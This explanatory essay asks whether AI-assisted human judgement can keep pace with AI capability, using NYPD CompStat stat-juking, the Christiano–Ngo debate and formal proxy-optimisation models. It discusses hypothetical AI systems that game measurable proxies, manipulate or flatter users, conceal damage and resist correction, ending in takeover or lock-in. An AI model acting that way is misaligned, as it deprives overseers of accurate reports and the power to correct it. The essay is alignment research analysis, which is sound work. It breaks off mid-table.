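# Can AI strengthen human judgement as fast as AI itself grows more capable? Arguments, experiments and the precedents of writing and the internet

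## The question and the ideas it needs

People train and judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems using measurable stand-ins for what they value, such as approval from human reviewers, test scores, hours of use and sales. A stand-in can stop matching what people value, and then someone has to notice and correct it. AI can help with that work by finding evidence, checking reasoning and setting out arguments. It can also make the work harder, because a more capable system finds more ways to raise a score and produces more than anyone can read. Researchers disagree about which effect will be larger. The problem is much older than AI, and one well-documented case comes from the New York City Police Department (NYPD).

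### CompStat

CompStat, short for "compare statistics", is the management system that the NYPD introduced in 1994 under Commissioner William Bratton. Its designer, Jack Maple, had been a sergeant in the subway police, where he covered his office walls with 55 feet of paper showing every station. His squad added a coloured dot for each robbery. Felonies in the subway fell by 30 per cent in two years, according to Reply All's podcast history of the system, *The Crime Machine, Part I* (2018).

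CompStat took the method citywide. Each precinct counted its crimes daily and sent the figures to headquarters. There, commanders took turns standing before a screen showing their figures while Maple questioned them. If robberies were up because of heroin, he would ask who was dealing it and whether anyone had debriefed the addicts. Commanders who could not answer faced humiliation and often dismissal. The figure that mattered most was index crime, a count of seven offences: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny (the more serious thefts) and car theft. According to Reply All, felonies had fallen by 39 per cent by the end of 1995, though criminologists have argued ever since over how much of the fall the police caused.

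The weakness was that the commanders whose careers depended on the figure also supervised the officers who produced it. FlowingData's *The Crime Machine* (2018), relaying the same podcast, reports that some of them refused to take victims' reports, wrote down something other than what had happened, or threw the paperwork away. In *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014), retired officers described the methods in more detail. One had seen a clear robbery split into a larceny and an assault, both misdemeanours and so outside the index. Officers also recorded thefts as "lost property" or lowered the value of the goods to keep the theft below grand larceny. Adrian Schoolcraft, a serving officer, secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim would come back to the station house.

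### How far reported crime parted from crime

In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, a widely read post on AI risk, Clarke (2020) writes that reported crime in New York was down 80 per cent in one year, while officers said in interviews that it was down only about 40 per cent. Clarke cites a podcast for this, but the main survey of officers does not support the claim. The 80 per cent was the department's figure for the whole period since 1990. In the survey, Eterno and colleagues asked retired officers whether they were confident in that figure, and 58.2 per cent said no. None of the nineteen questions asked for an alternative estimate, and the 40 per cent figure does not appear in the results.

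They measured officers' knowledge of manipulation and pressure from management, grouping the officers by year of retirement. CompStat began after the first group retired and before the second group did.

| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of reports changed to improve the figures | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Pressure to reduce index crime (1–10) | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
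| Pressure to downgrade index crimes (1–10) | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report accurately (1–10) | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

When CompStat arrived, management pushed harder for low crime and slightly harder for honest records. Later, the pressure for low crime kept growing, while the pressure for honest records returned to its pre-CompStat level (last row).

The survey has limits. The researchers e-mailed 4,069 retirees and 48 per cent replied, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Fuller raises this worry in *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* and sets the results against the criminologist Franklin Zimring's evidence that the fall in crime was real. "Personal knowledge" could include what officers heard from someone else. The 55.5 per cent figure is the share of officers who know of a doctored report, not the share of reports that officers doctored, so it is compatible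 with a small distortion or a large one.

Other records narrow the range somewhat. If recorded crime fell by 80 per cent and actual crime by only 40, then for every 100 crimes at the start there would later be 60, and the police would be recording only 20 of them, or one in three. Murder is hard to hide, and the murder figures don't support an error that large. The city had 1,946 murders in 1993, by Reply All's count, and 305 homicides in 2025, according to West Side Rag (2026), a fall of 84 per cent. The assault figures cast more doubt on the police counts. Eterno and colleagues cite city health statistics showing that emergency-room visits for assault rose by 90 per cent between 1999 and 2006, while the NYPD reported a substantial decline. But the hospital counts have faults too. The same source lists only 224 visits for firearm assaults in 1999, which is implausibly few for a city of eight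 million.

In 2013 two former federal prosecutors who had reviewed the department's audits concluded that misclassification "may have an appreciable effect on certain reported crime rates" (Morganteen, 2013). Nobody has established how large that effect was. The fall in crime was probably real and large, but officers probably exaggerated it, so the neat contrast of 80 and 40 should be dropped.

Even small errors can mislead, because officials make so much of small changes. Vital City (2026), a New York civic journal, compared first announcements with later figures for 95 months and found that the police had revised every total upwards, by 2.7 per cent on average. It attributes the revisions mainly to ordinary reclassification, such as upgrading a misdemeanour assault to a felony because of a medical record, and not to fraud. But a correction of that size can erase most of an announced fall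 in crime. *Crime is mostly down in NYC* (Lane, 2026) reports that the department announced a 3.4 per cent fall in major crime for the second quarter of 2025, which shrank to 0.5 per cent after the audits.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Reported crime is a proxy for crime, but it would be an imperfect one even if every officer were honest, because many victims never go to the police. R Street Institute's *Crime is falling, officials say* uses national data in which this is true of about 70 per cent of property-crime victims. Crime is in turn a proxy for safety, which is only part of what residents want from a police force.

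Some faults in a proxy are matters of fact. An auditor with the victim's statement and the rulebook can usually find out whether a man took a wallet by force. But no audit could settle whether the index total gives each crime the right weight. It counts a murder and a grand larceny as one each, and Vital City puts the yearly numbers at about 309 and 48,000, so the total changes much more with theft than with killing. A value-laden proxy is one whose choice or correction requires a judgement about what matters, and not only about facts.

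CompStat's other numbers raise the same difficulty. Commanders also wanted evidence of police activity, and Pedro Serrano, an officer in the Bronx, told Reply All about an overtime shift on which each officer had to write five summonses. His van stopped beside a man standing alone outside a shop early in the morning, and an officer cited him for blocking pedestrian traffic. The summons was real and the officers counted it correctly, so someone who objects to it is objecting to what the department wanted.

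Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people put strong pressure on the measure. The psychologist Donald Campbell made much the same claim in 1976 about social statistics used to make decisions. A police commander, for example, can lower reported crime by preventing robberies or by relabelling them. While some robberies are easy to prevent, reported and actual crime both fall. As those run out, relabelling becomes the easier way to lower the figure further. Eterno and colleagues suggest that this happened in New York, where reported crime had already fallen by more than 60 per cent by 2001 and further falls were harder to sustain. An AI system trained to win reviewers' approval can likewise win it by being right or by sounding right. The law describes a tendency, and researchers use formal models of proxies to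 work out when the gap between measure and goal is mild and when it is ruinous.

### Who noticed, and who could act

A crime figure can fall because fewer robberies happen or because officers record fewer of them, and the figure alone doesn't show which. To find out, someone has to know what the figure is for, get evidence from another source, and judge whether something has gone wrong.

Schoolcraft did all of that. This American Life's *Is That a Tape Recorder in Your Pocket* recounts how he recorded his precinct for 17 months. HuffPost (2012) reported that after he presented his evidence, police officials had him committed to a psychiatric hospital against his will. An internal investigation later confirmed his allegations. Mark Pomerantz had more standing, as chairman of the mayor's own anti-corruption commission, but the department would not let him see its crime reports and he resigned.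 Both men had good judgement, but Schoolcraft lacked the power to act on it and Pomerantz lacked access to the records he needed.

AI could strengthen this kind of judgement or weaken it. A tool that helps an auditor find suspicious reports would also help a commander write reports that arouse no suspicion. Clarke argues that people who tamper with figures tend to get caught because outsiders can more or less follow how human institutions work, and that machine-learning systems are harder to understand. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that such systems are easier to inspect than individual people, and that the worry applies mainly if a single system replaces a whole institution. Their disagreement depends partly on how much work people hand over to AI, which is a matter of choice as well as technology.

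### Amplification, pace and influence

Amplification is how much better people can work things out or make judgements with a tool than without it. If an auditor finds ten misclassified robberies a day by hand and forty with software, the amplification is thirty a day. This comparison does not take into account the total number of misclassified robberies.

Keeping pace with AI is a more demanding standard than amplifying human judgement. Human judgement, together with its tools, keeps pace if it improves at least as fast as the task of judging AI grows harder. If people judge twice as well but the task becomes three times as hard, they have fallen behind. Neither quantity has a natural unit, so any experiment has to use a proxy, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

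An absolute gain in human judgement compares people with their earlier selves, while a relative gain compares their influence with that of automated reasoning. Suppose the people of a city do 100 units of reasoning a year about how to run it, and automated systems do another 100. Ten years later, with AI's help, the people do 200 units of the same quality, a twofold absolute gain, but the automated systems do 1,800. The human share has fallen from a half to a tenth (200 out of 2,000). To keep their half, the people would have needed an eighteenfold gain.

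The example assumes that people's influence is proportional to how much of the reasoning they do, but often it isn't. A judge reads a fraction of what the lawyers have written and still decides the case. People who do a tenth of the thinking could keep control if they understood enough of the rest to overrule it, and if their decisions took effect. Unlike the judge, Schoolcraft understood perfectly well but had no power to overrule anyone.

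Clarke gives a harsher precedent, the colonisation of New Zealand. Trade with the British at first made Māori tribes richer in absolute terms, and each tribe had reason to sell land for guns and tools. The sales let more settlers in, and within about a century of first contact the British had much of the control over the country's future. This case concerns wealth and land, not reasoning, so we cannot use it to predict what AI will do. But it shows that the same exchange can make a group better off in absolute terms and reduce its influence.

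### Finding facts, checking work, deciding what is worth wanting

"Better judgement" covers at least three activities, and AI may help with them very unequally.

Finding facts means learning what happened. Lane reports that NYPD staff examine about 300,000 crime complaints. Software could compare all of them with emergency calls and hospital records, which no team of auditors has time to do. Checking work means deciding whether someone else's answer is right, for example whether a crime counts as a felony under the rules, given the victim's statement. Reviewers of AI systems face the same task when they read a program or a proof that they could not have written themselves. In both activities, later evidence often provides an answer, such as a medical examiner's ruling on a death or a program crash.

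The third activity is deciding what is worth wanting, and it has no independent check like the medical examiner. It includes deciding whether the seven felonies are the right things to count, how many prevented burglaries would justify stopping people on the pavement, and whether residents should trade some safety for being left alone. An assistant might raise considerations that people had missed, or report how the policy looks to those whom officers stop. It might also talk people into a view they would reject after a month's thought. These outcomes can look alike from outside, because in both cases people change their minds and feel wiser. People can test the new view against longer reflection and other people's objections, but applying those tests also takes judgement.

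This is why evidence about the first two activities doesn't automatically apply to the third. Using value-laden proxies well requires all three, and a society could become very good at auditing its crime figures while giving less and less thought to whether they were the right figures to track.

### The question and the evidence

As AI systems grow more capable, will people who use AI get better at noticing and correcting bad proxies, including value-laden ones, at least as fast as the work gets harder? And will their corrections still change what happens? If people improve fast enough but their corrections no longer change what happens, they will be wiser but less influential. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose scenario Clarke set out to clarify, argued that human reasoning may end up in roughly that position.

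Four kinds of evidence bear on this question. Arguments and formal models can identify the conditions under which people fall behind AI, though their conclusions depend on assumptions about growth and influence that nobody has measured. Writing, print and the internet provide long records of how tools changed the way people think, but those tools did no reasoning themselves. Controlled experiments can separate the effect of an AI assistant from everything else, most cleanly when a question has a known answer, but they typically last hours or weeks. Observation of AI in ordinary use covers real stakes and habits, but the companies that hold the records often choose what to measure.

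## The dispute over whether human reasoning falls behind

Most of this dispute is about an argument Paul Christiano made while working at OpenAI, in a post on the forum LessWrong (paulfchristiano, 2019). *What failure looks like* describes two ways people could lose control of the future if they fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want. Part one, "You get what you measure", is about AI systems that score well on every measure people have, while people gradually lose their say in where society goes. Part two is about AI systems that seek power.

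### Christiano's argument

Christiano opens with the example of an election. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many appeals and keep the ones that work. This method can't be used to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick result separates good help from bad. Christiano lists five pairs of goals that differ in this way, and thanks Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, for the clearest, which is about persuasion.

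| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading me | Helping me find out what is true |
| Reducing my feeling of uncertainty | Increasing my knowledge of the world |
| Improving my reported satisfaction with life | Helping me live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing my wealth on paper | Increasing my real control over resources |

The pair about crime is the CompStat problem. The rest of the argument has six premises, though Christiano didn't fully state the third until a later exchange.

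1. Trial and error works for goals whose success people can measure soon and cheaply. Other goals require an understanding of why an action would do good.
2. Machine learning widens the gap between these goals, because it can search through far more strategies than any person or firm could try.
3. Organisations that pursue measurable goals therefore succeed more often, and they come to control a growing share of resources.
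4. Under that much pressure, the proxies part from the goals behind them.
5. For a while people notice this and repair the proxies. As the whole system grows more complex, the repair becomes too hard for human reasoning, and people hand it over to more trial and error, which again aims at something measurable.
6. By then stopping is very hard. States that slow down fall behind, and the automated systems together work against any large repair.

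Human intentions then become one weak influence among many on the future. People may keep getting richer, and educated people may never agree that anything has gone wrong. Christiano imagines investors who spend the profits of automated companies trying to improve the world, and whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

The second premise applies only to machine learning as developers practise it, which mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works. When Tobias Baumann asked in the comments why a generally intelligent system couldn't pursue hard-to-measure goals just as well, Christiano agreed that nothing about AI in general rules this out.

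Amplification is most relevant to the fifth premise, which compares how fast the repair work gets harder with how fast people get better at it, but Christiano does not estimate either rate.

### Early replies about amplification

In a comment on Christiano's post, Rohin Shah wrote that part one seems to assume human reasoning stays as powerful as it is now, whereas people could plausibly use more capable AI to improve their reasoning. He therefore expected the problem to be solved by default, and added that Christiano himself had been promoting this use of AI.

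Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought a half-good outcome would not last. If people had AI that served them fairly well, they would immediately use it to build AI that served them better and to reverse damage such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose almost everything. A reader called SoerenMind replied that a system with slightly wrong aims might still pursue them when asked to fix the problem. Shulman's approach is most plausible if people can check the system's solutions, including those they couldn't have produced themselves.

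Christiano was closer to his critics than his post's title suggests. The post describes what he thought failure would look like if it came, but he told Shulman that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

None of these commenters compared AI with paper or the internet as an aid to thinking. Pace's 2020 summary of the post and its discussion, also titled *What Failure Looks Like*, comes nearest, but it uses the internet and money as examples of technologies that people have come to depend on. Under the original post, a reader called niplav mentioned the internet as a drain on people's attention. Richard Ngo made the optimistic comparison in 2021, using Google search as his example.

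### Dantzig's diet and two other objections

In late 2019, the LessWrong user Grue_Slinky gave three reasons to doubt part one, but did not claim that any was decisive.

In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for linear optimisation, or finding the quantities that make some total as large or as small as possible within fixed limits. It solved many problems that had been out of reach, and Dantzig decided to use it to plan his meals. He gathered data on foods, set the coefficients carefully, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar, so he removed vinegar from the list of foods. The next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

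Grue_Slinky thinks this is how new methods normally develop. People try them on everything, notice where they fail and stop using them there, and the attempts rarely do much harm. Someone in 1950 might have feared that people in the age of the algorithm would forget love, honour and justice because nobody could compute them, but that didn't happen.

The story supports a weaker claim than this. Dantzig could easily see that a recommendation of 500 gallons of vinegar was wrong, and it had no effect unless someone followed it. One reader replied that early algorithms only gave recommendations, which people could ignore, while part one concerns systems that act on their own and make subtler mistakes. Another thought the scenario applied only once AI was responsible for perhaps 90 per cent of the economy, for which history has no real precedent. Dantzig also never repaired his proxy. Each fix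 produced a new absurd result, and he escaped the problem because he could abandon the exercise and eat normally, an option that Christiano's sixth premise rules out.

Grue_Slinky also objected that there was no sign of the problem yet, arguing that companies had deployed plenty of machine learning by 2019 and that some sign should appear well before AI reaches human level. Readers disagreed about what would count as a sign. One pointed to the worry about biased classifiers, since nobody can measure fairness directly. Another cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim, which Clarke also repeats, that click-maximising algorithms push users towards political extremes because extreme users are more predictable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had asked under Christiano's post whether part one simply described current events.

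Christiano himself doesn't accept the Facebook newsfeed as an example. He later told Ngo that the newsfeed steers the world towards polarisation about as much as a toaster steers it towards more toast, because the effect is a by-product that would not grow as the technology improved. Careful readers disagree about whether the trend is absent or everywhere, so the claim must be stated more precisely before evidence can count for or against it.

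The remaining objection was that part one singles out ease of measurement for no clear reason. Deep learning in 2019 also needed huge datasets and was weak at cause and effect, so one could equally predict that AI would transform microeconomics and leave macroeconomics alone, because a country's GDP gives at most a few hundred data points. A writer could invent a story of things going wrong from any such weakness. One reader answered that the other weaknesses looked temporary, and that getting systems to do what people mean, instead of what they measure, was the problem most likely to stay unsolved, though he expected developers to solve it too. Measurement may also differ from the other weaknesses because developers who lack data can collect more, but no amount of data gives them something to train on if they can't tell good results from bad.

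### Ngo's case and the reply about relative influence

Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made the fullest case against part one in 2021. He argued that new technologies usually do more good than harm, and that people tend to stop the plainly bad uses. Google's search engine, for example, mainly optimises things that are easy to measure, yet gives people much better access to information than they had before. He expected narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, to improve people's ability to steer in many ways. Translation would help them coordinate, scientists would find patterns they had missed, and economic policymakers would have better information. He thought a prediction of catastrophe needed exceptional evidence, and he could find only "half a blog post" and Clarke's follow-up to it.

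He doubted that competition would leave anyone without a choice. Politicians are slow to pursue even the measures economists recommend, and he thought voters hardly scrutinise laws as it is. The largest technology companies have cash reserves in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they can afford some restraint, and governments can punish them if they show none. An automated economy might also be easier to understand than the present one, because planners could track many more variables.

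Ngo also asked how a police system could hide its failures when surveys and studies would reveal them. The survey of retired New York officers did reveal the manipulation, but only many years after it began, which suggests that outside evidence of this kind works as a check, but slowly.

Christiano didn't dispute the benefits but argued that they don't change his conclusion. Human beings are currently almost the only thing that deliberately steers the future, and AI introduces a new kind of reasoning that can also steer it. Automated reasoners can also use everything on Ngo's list, including better search and faster science. People could therefore gain enormously in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks.

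Ngo replied that this showed a possible harm, but that Christiano still had to show it would outweigh the benefits of better human reasoning. He said he would have made the same objection to someone who warned a few centuries ago that human physical power would lose out to machines. Christiano answered that physical power serves every long-term goal about equally well, whereas automated reasoning may better serve the goals that arise naturally from training or that training happens to produce. He thought that whether the benefits outweigh the harms was irrelevant to a claim about who steers in the very long run.

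Engines now do most of the heavy work that muscle once did, but people still decide what the work is for, because the same pump can drain a mine or supply a hospital. A shrinking human share of the total is therefore harmless by itself. In Christiano's argument, the harm arises because reasoning becomes easy for goals in the left-hand column of the table and stays hard for those in the right-hand column. An assistant that makes people much better at pursuing measurable goals would not narrow that gap.

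### Cheap measures, expensive measures and what remained in dispute

Part of the exchange rested on a misreading. Ngo had taken part one to be about narrow systems that understand little and work by trial and error, and he objected that such systems could never plan an extortion scheme or suppress an inquiry. Christiano explained that the developers work by trial and error, since they choose between systems by results without understanding them, while the systems themselves may understand the world very well. Ngo then added a note to his essay that he no longer fully endorsed the section, and told Christiano that he was much more sympathetic to the argument as he now understood it. The correction answers his objection about narrow systems but doesn't affect his point that AI could improve human steering.

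Ngo's best remaining argument distinguished measures used to train a system from measures used to judge it after release. Training requires a very large number of measurements, so each must be cheap, such as a reviewer's rating of a single answer. Measures too expensive for training can still be good enough to judge a released system and decide whether to withdraw it. Ngo expected thousands of people across whole academic disciplines to spend years studying what the most powerful systems did. A system that had never trained on those studies would have had no practice at fooling them. Another participant suggested that judging a deployed system could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a piece of training feedback, because people need to do it only once.

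Christiano thought the gap would be smaller. Developers want systems that do well on the expensive measures too, so they will look for ways to train for them. They could train a model to predict the results of those measures and use its predictions as feedback. He thought that collecting 10,000 past examples of year-long plans was quite realistic. And if training can already stretch from one-second tasks to one-month tasks, a factor of about 2.6 million, extending it to two years is only another factor of 24. His deeper point was that even the expensive measures are only proxies for what people care about. He asked Ngo to imagine people rating a system's work after a week for training and after a year for deployment, when they really care about how it looks after a century. A system could learn to do well on both ratings and still produce work that looks bad after a century.

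Ngo countered that choosing systems by watching them for a year at a time puts very weak pressure on them because it is so slow. Most optimisation comes from deliberate design and from trials lasting days or weeks.

The expensive measures depend on human judgement, because they consist largely of people studying what a system has done. AI assistance could make these studies better and bring them closer to what people care about. But it would also make them cheaper, and developers can train on a measure once it is cheap enough. If amplification succeeded in this way, Ngo's safeguard would disappear unless developers deliberately kept some measures out of training. Hospital records were a useful check on New York's assault figures partly because no police commander's promotion depended on them.

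The two men still disagreed about how a system's aims carry over from training to longer and unfamiliar tasks. Ngo expected a system trained on many instructions to learn something close to "follow instructions", since for most of its training it would be poor at fooling anyone. Christiano thought it might just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instruction would rate highly. The two aims look the same over short tasks, but they lead to different behaviour when a pleasing answer differs from a good one, as in sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

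Christiano's and Ngo's estimates may have differed only slightly. Christiano said he often argued against pessimists that the chance of a good result, if people really tried, was at least 25 or 50 per cent, and against optimists that it was at most 50 or 75 per cent. He suspected that he and Ngo had mostly failed to communicate.

### Would better judgement prevent lock-in?

Even if people lose influence in this way, they might later regain it. The loss is permanent only if it ends in lock-in, a state that people can no longer reverse, even if they regret it. Clarke proposed five routes to lock-in, assuming that intent alignment remains unsolved and AI runs a very large part of the economy. Amplified judgement would help against some of these routes much more than others.

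Better judgement would help least against short-term competition, which traps even people who understand their position. Clarke imagines a police chief who realises that a predictive algorithm produces perverse results but keeps it, because dropping it would probably raise reported crime and harm the chief's career. The agricultural revolution may be a much older case. On one disputed reading of the skeletal evidence, farming made people less healthy, but farmers outnumbered foragers and displaced them, so even a community that saw the harm could not refuse to farm without risking displacement. AI might make agreements between rivals easier to negotiate and monitor, but that is different from improving anyone's judgement.

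Shah questioned the policing example because people who thought it over might prefer lower crime with a biased algorithm to higher crime with only human bias. Whether the chief has a problem at all is a question of value, and amplified judgement would have to help answer that question too.

AI could help somewhat more with regulatory capture, in which influential people who profit from a bad proxy block reform. Clarke cites the $17 million that Facebook spent on lobbying the US government in 2019 and the €251 million that five oil companies had spent on lobbying the EU since 2010. A regulator with a capable assistant could test a company's claims without depending on the company's experts. But the company would have assistants too, and probably more money to run them.

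Amplification should help most when it is genuinely ambiguous whether something is wrong. In Clarke's scenario, income, health and reported satisfaction all look excellent because those are the figures that the AI systems pursue. People who suspect a problem have only a vague feeling to go on. An AI that helped them find independent evidence, or state their suspicion precisely enough to test, would reduce the ambiguity considerably, but one that was better at persuading than informing would make it worse. Clarke adds that misinformation can do harm without convincing anyone of anything false, by distracting people who are trying to understand the problem.

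Timing matters most with dependency. Clarke asks how people would respond to research showing that electricity would eventually make the future worse than it could have been. They would modify the grid and look for flaws in the research, but they would be unlikely to switch the electricity off. Reliance on AI could go deeper because of deskilling, in which people lose the ability to work unaided after a tool takes over the tasks that kept them in practice. If AI did the work of most doctors and lawyers, societies would probably close most medical and law schools to save money. Good judgement could prevent this while the schools are still open, but after they close, people may be unable to do much about it even if they understand exactly what has happened.

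Clarke's last route is opposition from the AI systems themselves, which might conceal the damage or resist repair. How far they would go depends on how general they are. A police system that aims only to minimise complaints by the end of the day would not run a long campaign against complaining, but it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could cut funding for research into better AI, or undermine the leaders of a reform movement. Better judgement helps people see through concealment, but it doesn't by itself give them the power over the system that they need to overcome open resistance.

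In a comment on Clarke's post, Shah wrote that dependency and opposition were the main reasons he expected lock-in, and that the other three mattered less. If he is right, amplification helps most against one of the less important routes to lock-in. To help against the two main ones, it has to work early, before people lose the skills and AI systems become strong enough to resist.

### Later statements, and what people can now test

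Christiano came to a similar view about opposition. In a later clarification, which a commenter called Mau posted under the original post, he treats the catastrophic versions of part one as a kind of misaligned power-seeking and calls such power-seeking the main way the problem gets locked in. This makes bad proxies less frightening by themselves, because people can keep correcting them until they face systems that resist correction, the subject of part two.

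He also revised the timing, conceding to Shulman as early as 2019 that part one was misleading on this point because the period in which people could still act might look quite brief to an onlooker. By 2021 his views had changed considerably in the details. He told Ngo that the slow decline might well end abruptly, and that people might not invest heavily in the problem until five to ten years before an explosion in growth. If so, tools that take a generation to improve judgement would arrive too late.

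Several of the premises were almost impossible to test in 2019, when AI systems could do little to help a reviewer check a program or an argument. Today's systems can help, so experimenters can ask reviewers to find faults in increasingly difficult work, with and without an AI assistant. If assisted reviewers catch a smaller share of the faults as the work gets harder, that supports the fifth premise.

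The fourth premise is testable too. Developers can train a system on a measure that is easy to collect and watch whether its score on a harder-to-collect measure levels off or falls. A similar test could inform the dispute between Ngo and Christiano, with a hurried reviewer's rating as the easy measure and a careful reviewer's verdict some months later as the hard one. In 2021 Christiano called this kind of generalisation a wide-open empirical question. To test the second premise, researchers can compare how well a system persuades people with how well it helps them find the truth, at least on questions where somebody knows the answer. They have no comparable score for how well it helps a person decide what kind of society to want.

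Testing the third premise would take years of data on whether organisations that hand decisions to AI grow faster than those that don't, and why. The sixth premise will stay uncertain the longest. Testers can check whether a particular system resists correction in a staged setting, but the only proof that a society can no longer change course would be that it tried and failed.

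## Models of proxies and judgement as capability grows

Christiano described a race between proxies that go wrong and people who repair them, but he gave no equations for it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out mathematically when a machine that pursues an incomplete proxy leaves people worse off, and how quickly people have to step in to prevent it.

### A proxy that leaves something out

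In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent them from maximising all of them at once. Someone gives a machine a proxy that counts only some of these attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step, raising the proxy as far as resources allow. Each attribute has a minimum value.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth works through a version with two attributes. Neth calls them happiness and beauty, but they could also be safety (x) and being left alone by the police (y). People care about the total, x + y. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either attribute uses twice as much of the resource as the one before, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The highest possible total is about 6.64, with x and y both at 3.32.

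Suppose the city measures only safety. It starts with 3 units of each attribute, which uses 16 of its 20 units of resources. The machine then raises x as high as possible.

| Stage | Safety (x) | Left alone (y) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Trading y for x | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Trading further | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
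| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Safety rises in every row, but the total rises only while the machine is using up spare resources. After that, each gain in safety reduces y, the amount of being left alone, and the same gain requires a larger and larger reduction. The last 0.08 of safety lowers y by a whole unit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a content recommender in the same way, with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so the proxy included only those two. Total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. The same happened with every other pair of attributes.

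### When maximising a proxy does harm

If the machine reaches the maximum of such a proxy, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further. This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions to guarantee harm. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, which they formalize by requiring certain sets of states to be compact. This tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute is worth less or takes more resources. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must have a low enough floor. Under these conditions, the machine will eventually push total value below any given level, whatever algorithm it uses.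 The model builds in some of this result by assuming that more of any attribute always takes more resources. A real city can sometimes make people safer without stopping anyone, for example by improving street lighting.

Neth thinks these conditions don't settle whether people end up worse off than they started. If the same city starts with 2 units of each attribute, maximising safety still raises the total from 4 to 4.25, because the floor limits how much of the other attribute is lost. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any scale of value with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

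Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is now above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. The city that starts at 3 and 3 meets the condition, because it can't do better than 4.25 with y at zero, but the city that starts at 2 and 2 doesn't. Maximising a proxy is therefore most dangerous for people who already have a lot of something they don't measure. Like the original result, Neth's concerns the long run, so it doesn't predict when the harm will occur, and Neth allows that a proxy may be fine for people who don't optimise it too hard.

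The loss from optimising a proxy also depends on how wrong the proxy is, and where. If a proxy never differs from true value by more than one point, maximising it loses at most two points, because it can undervalue the best option by one and overvalue the chosen option by one. A large loss requires the proxy to be badly wrong somewhere, and a strong optimiser is good at finding that place. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus a random error. If the errors are normally distributed, enormous ones almost never occur and Goodhart's law is very weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormously good outcomes, and among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a worse result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the reverse case, benign Goodhart,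 in which the goal has the thicker tail and optimisation stays useful. It is hard to tell from everyday cases which kind of proxy one has, because the two kinds differ at the extremes.

A seemingly small error in a proxy can also be ruinous if a machine can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the true goal earns a large reward, but the machine must then wait a very long time for another chance. A faulty proxy gives a twentieth of that reward for being at an intermediate step towards the goal. The machine then earns the most by staying at that step forever. A police department that gives credit for every summons, as a means to safety, runs much the same risk.

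### Correcting the proxy in time

All of this assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who inspects the world at regular intervals and can change the proxy or switch the machine off. In the city, suppose a reviewer inspects when safety has reached 3.58 and y is still 3. Resources now do more good if they go to y, so the reviewer tells the machine to maximise y instead. The machine reduces safety to raise y, and if the reviewer stops it when the two are equal, the city's total is as high as it can be.

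A faster machine could reach x = 4.25 and y = 0 before the first review. The reviewer then switches the proxy to y, and by the next review the machine has moved to x = 0 and y = 4.25. The total is 4.25 at every review, even though the reviewer makes the right correction every time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can therefore guarantee improvement only if the machine doesn't change the world too quickly relative to the time people take to react. They also assume that it wastes nothing, so it never lowers one attribute except to raise another. If the machine might waste resources, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. Finally, they assume that the machine doesn't stop people from changing its proxy, which contradicts Christiano's sixth premise.

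Neth points out that this reviewer must be able to measure every attribute and know how much each one currently matters. People use proxies largely because they can't do that. As a less demanding method, Neth suggests letting the machine run while things are getting better overall, stopping it when they get worse, and then trying another proxy. People then need to know only the direction of change, but even that can be hard to judge, because harm may arrive late and unrelated events may hide it. Both methods depend on timely human judgement.

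### A condition on growth rates

The following model is the author's illustration, and its exponents are invented. Let C be the capability of AI systems. People who use these systems as assistants judge better as C grows, so let their judgement grow as Cᵃ. More capable systems also do work that is harder to judge, so let the judgement needed grow as Cᵇ. If the two start equal, people's judgement keeps pace only if a is at least b.

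| Capability multiplied by | Judgement (a = 0.5) | Need if b = 0.4 | Need if b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 18.4 |

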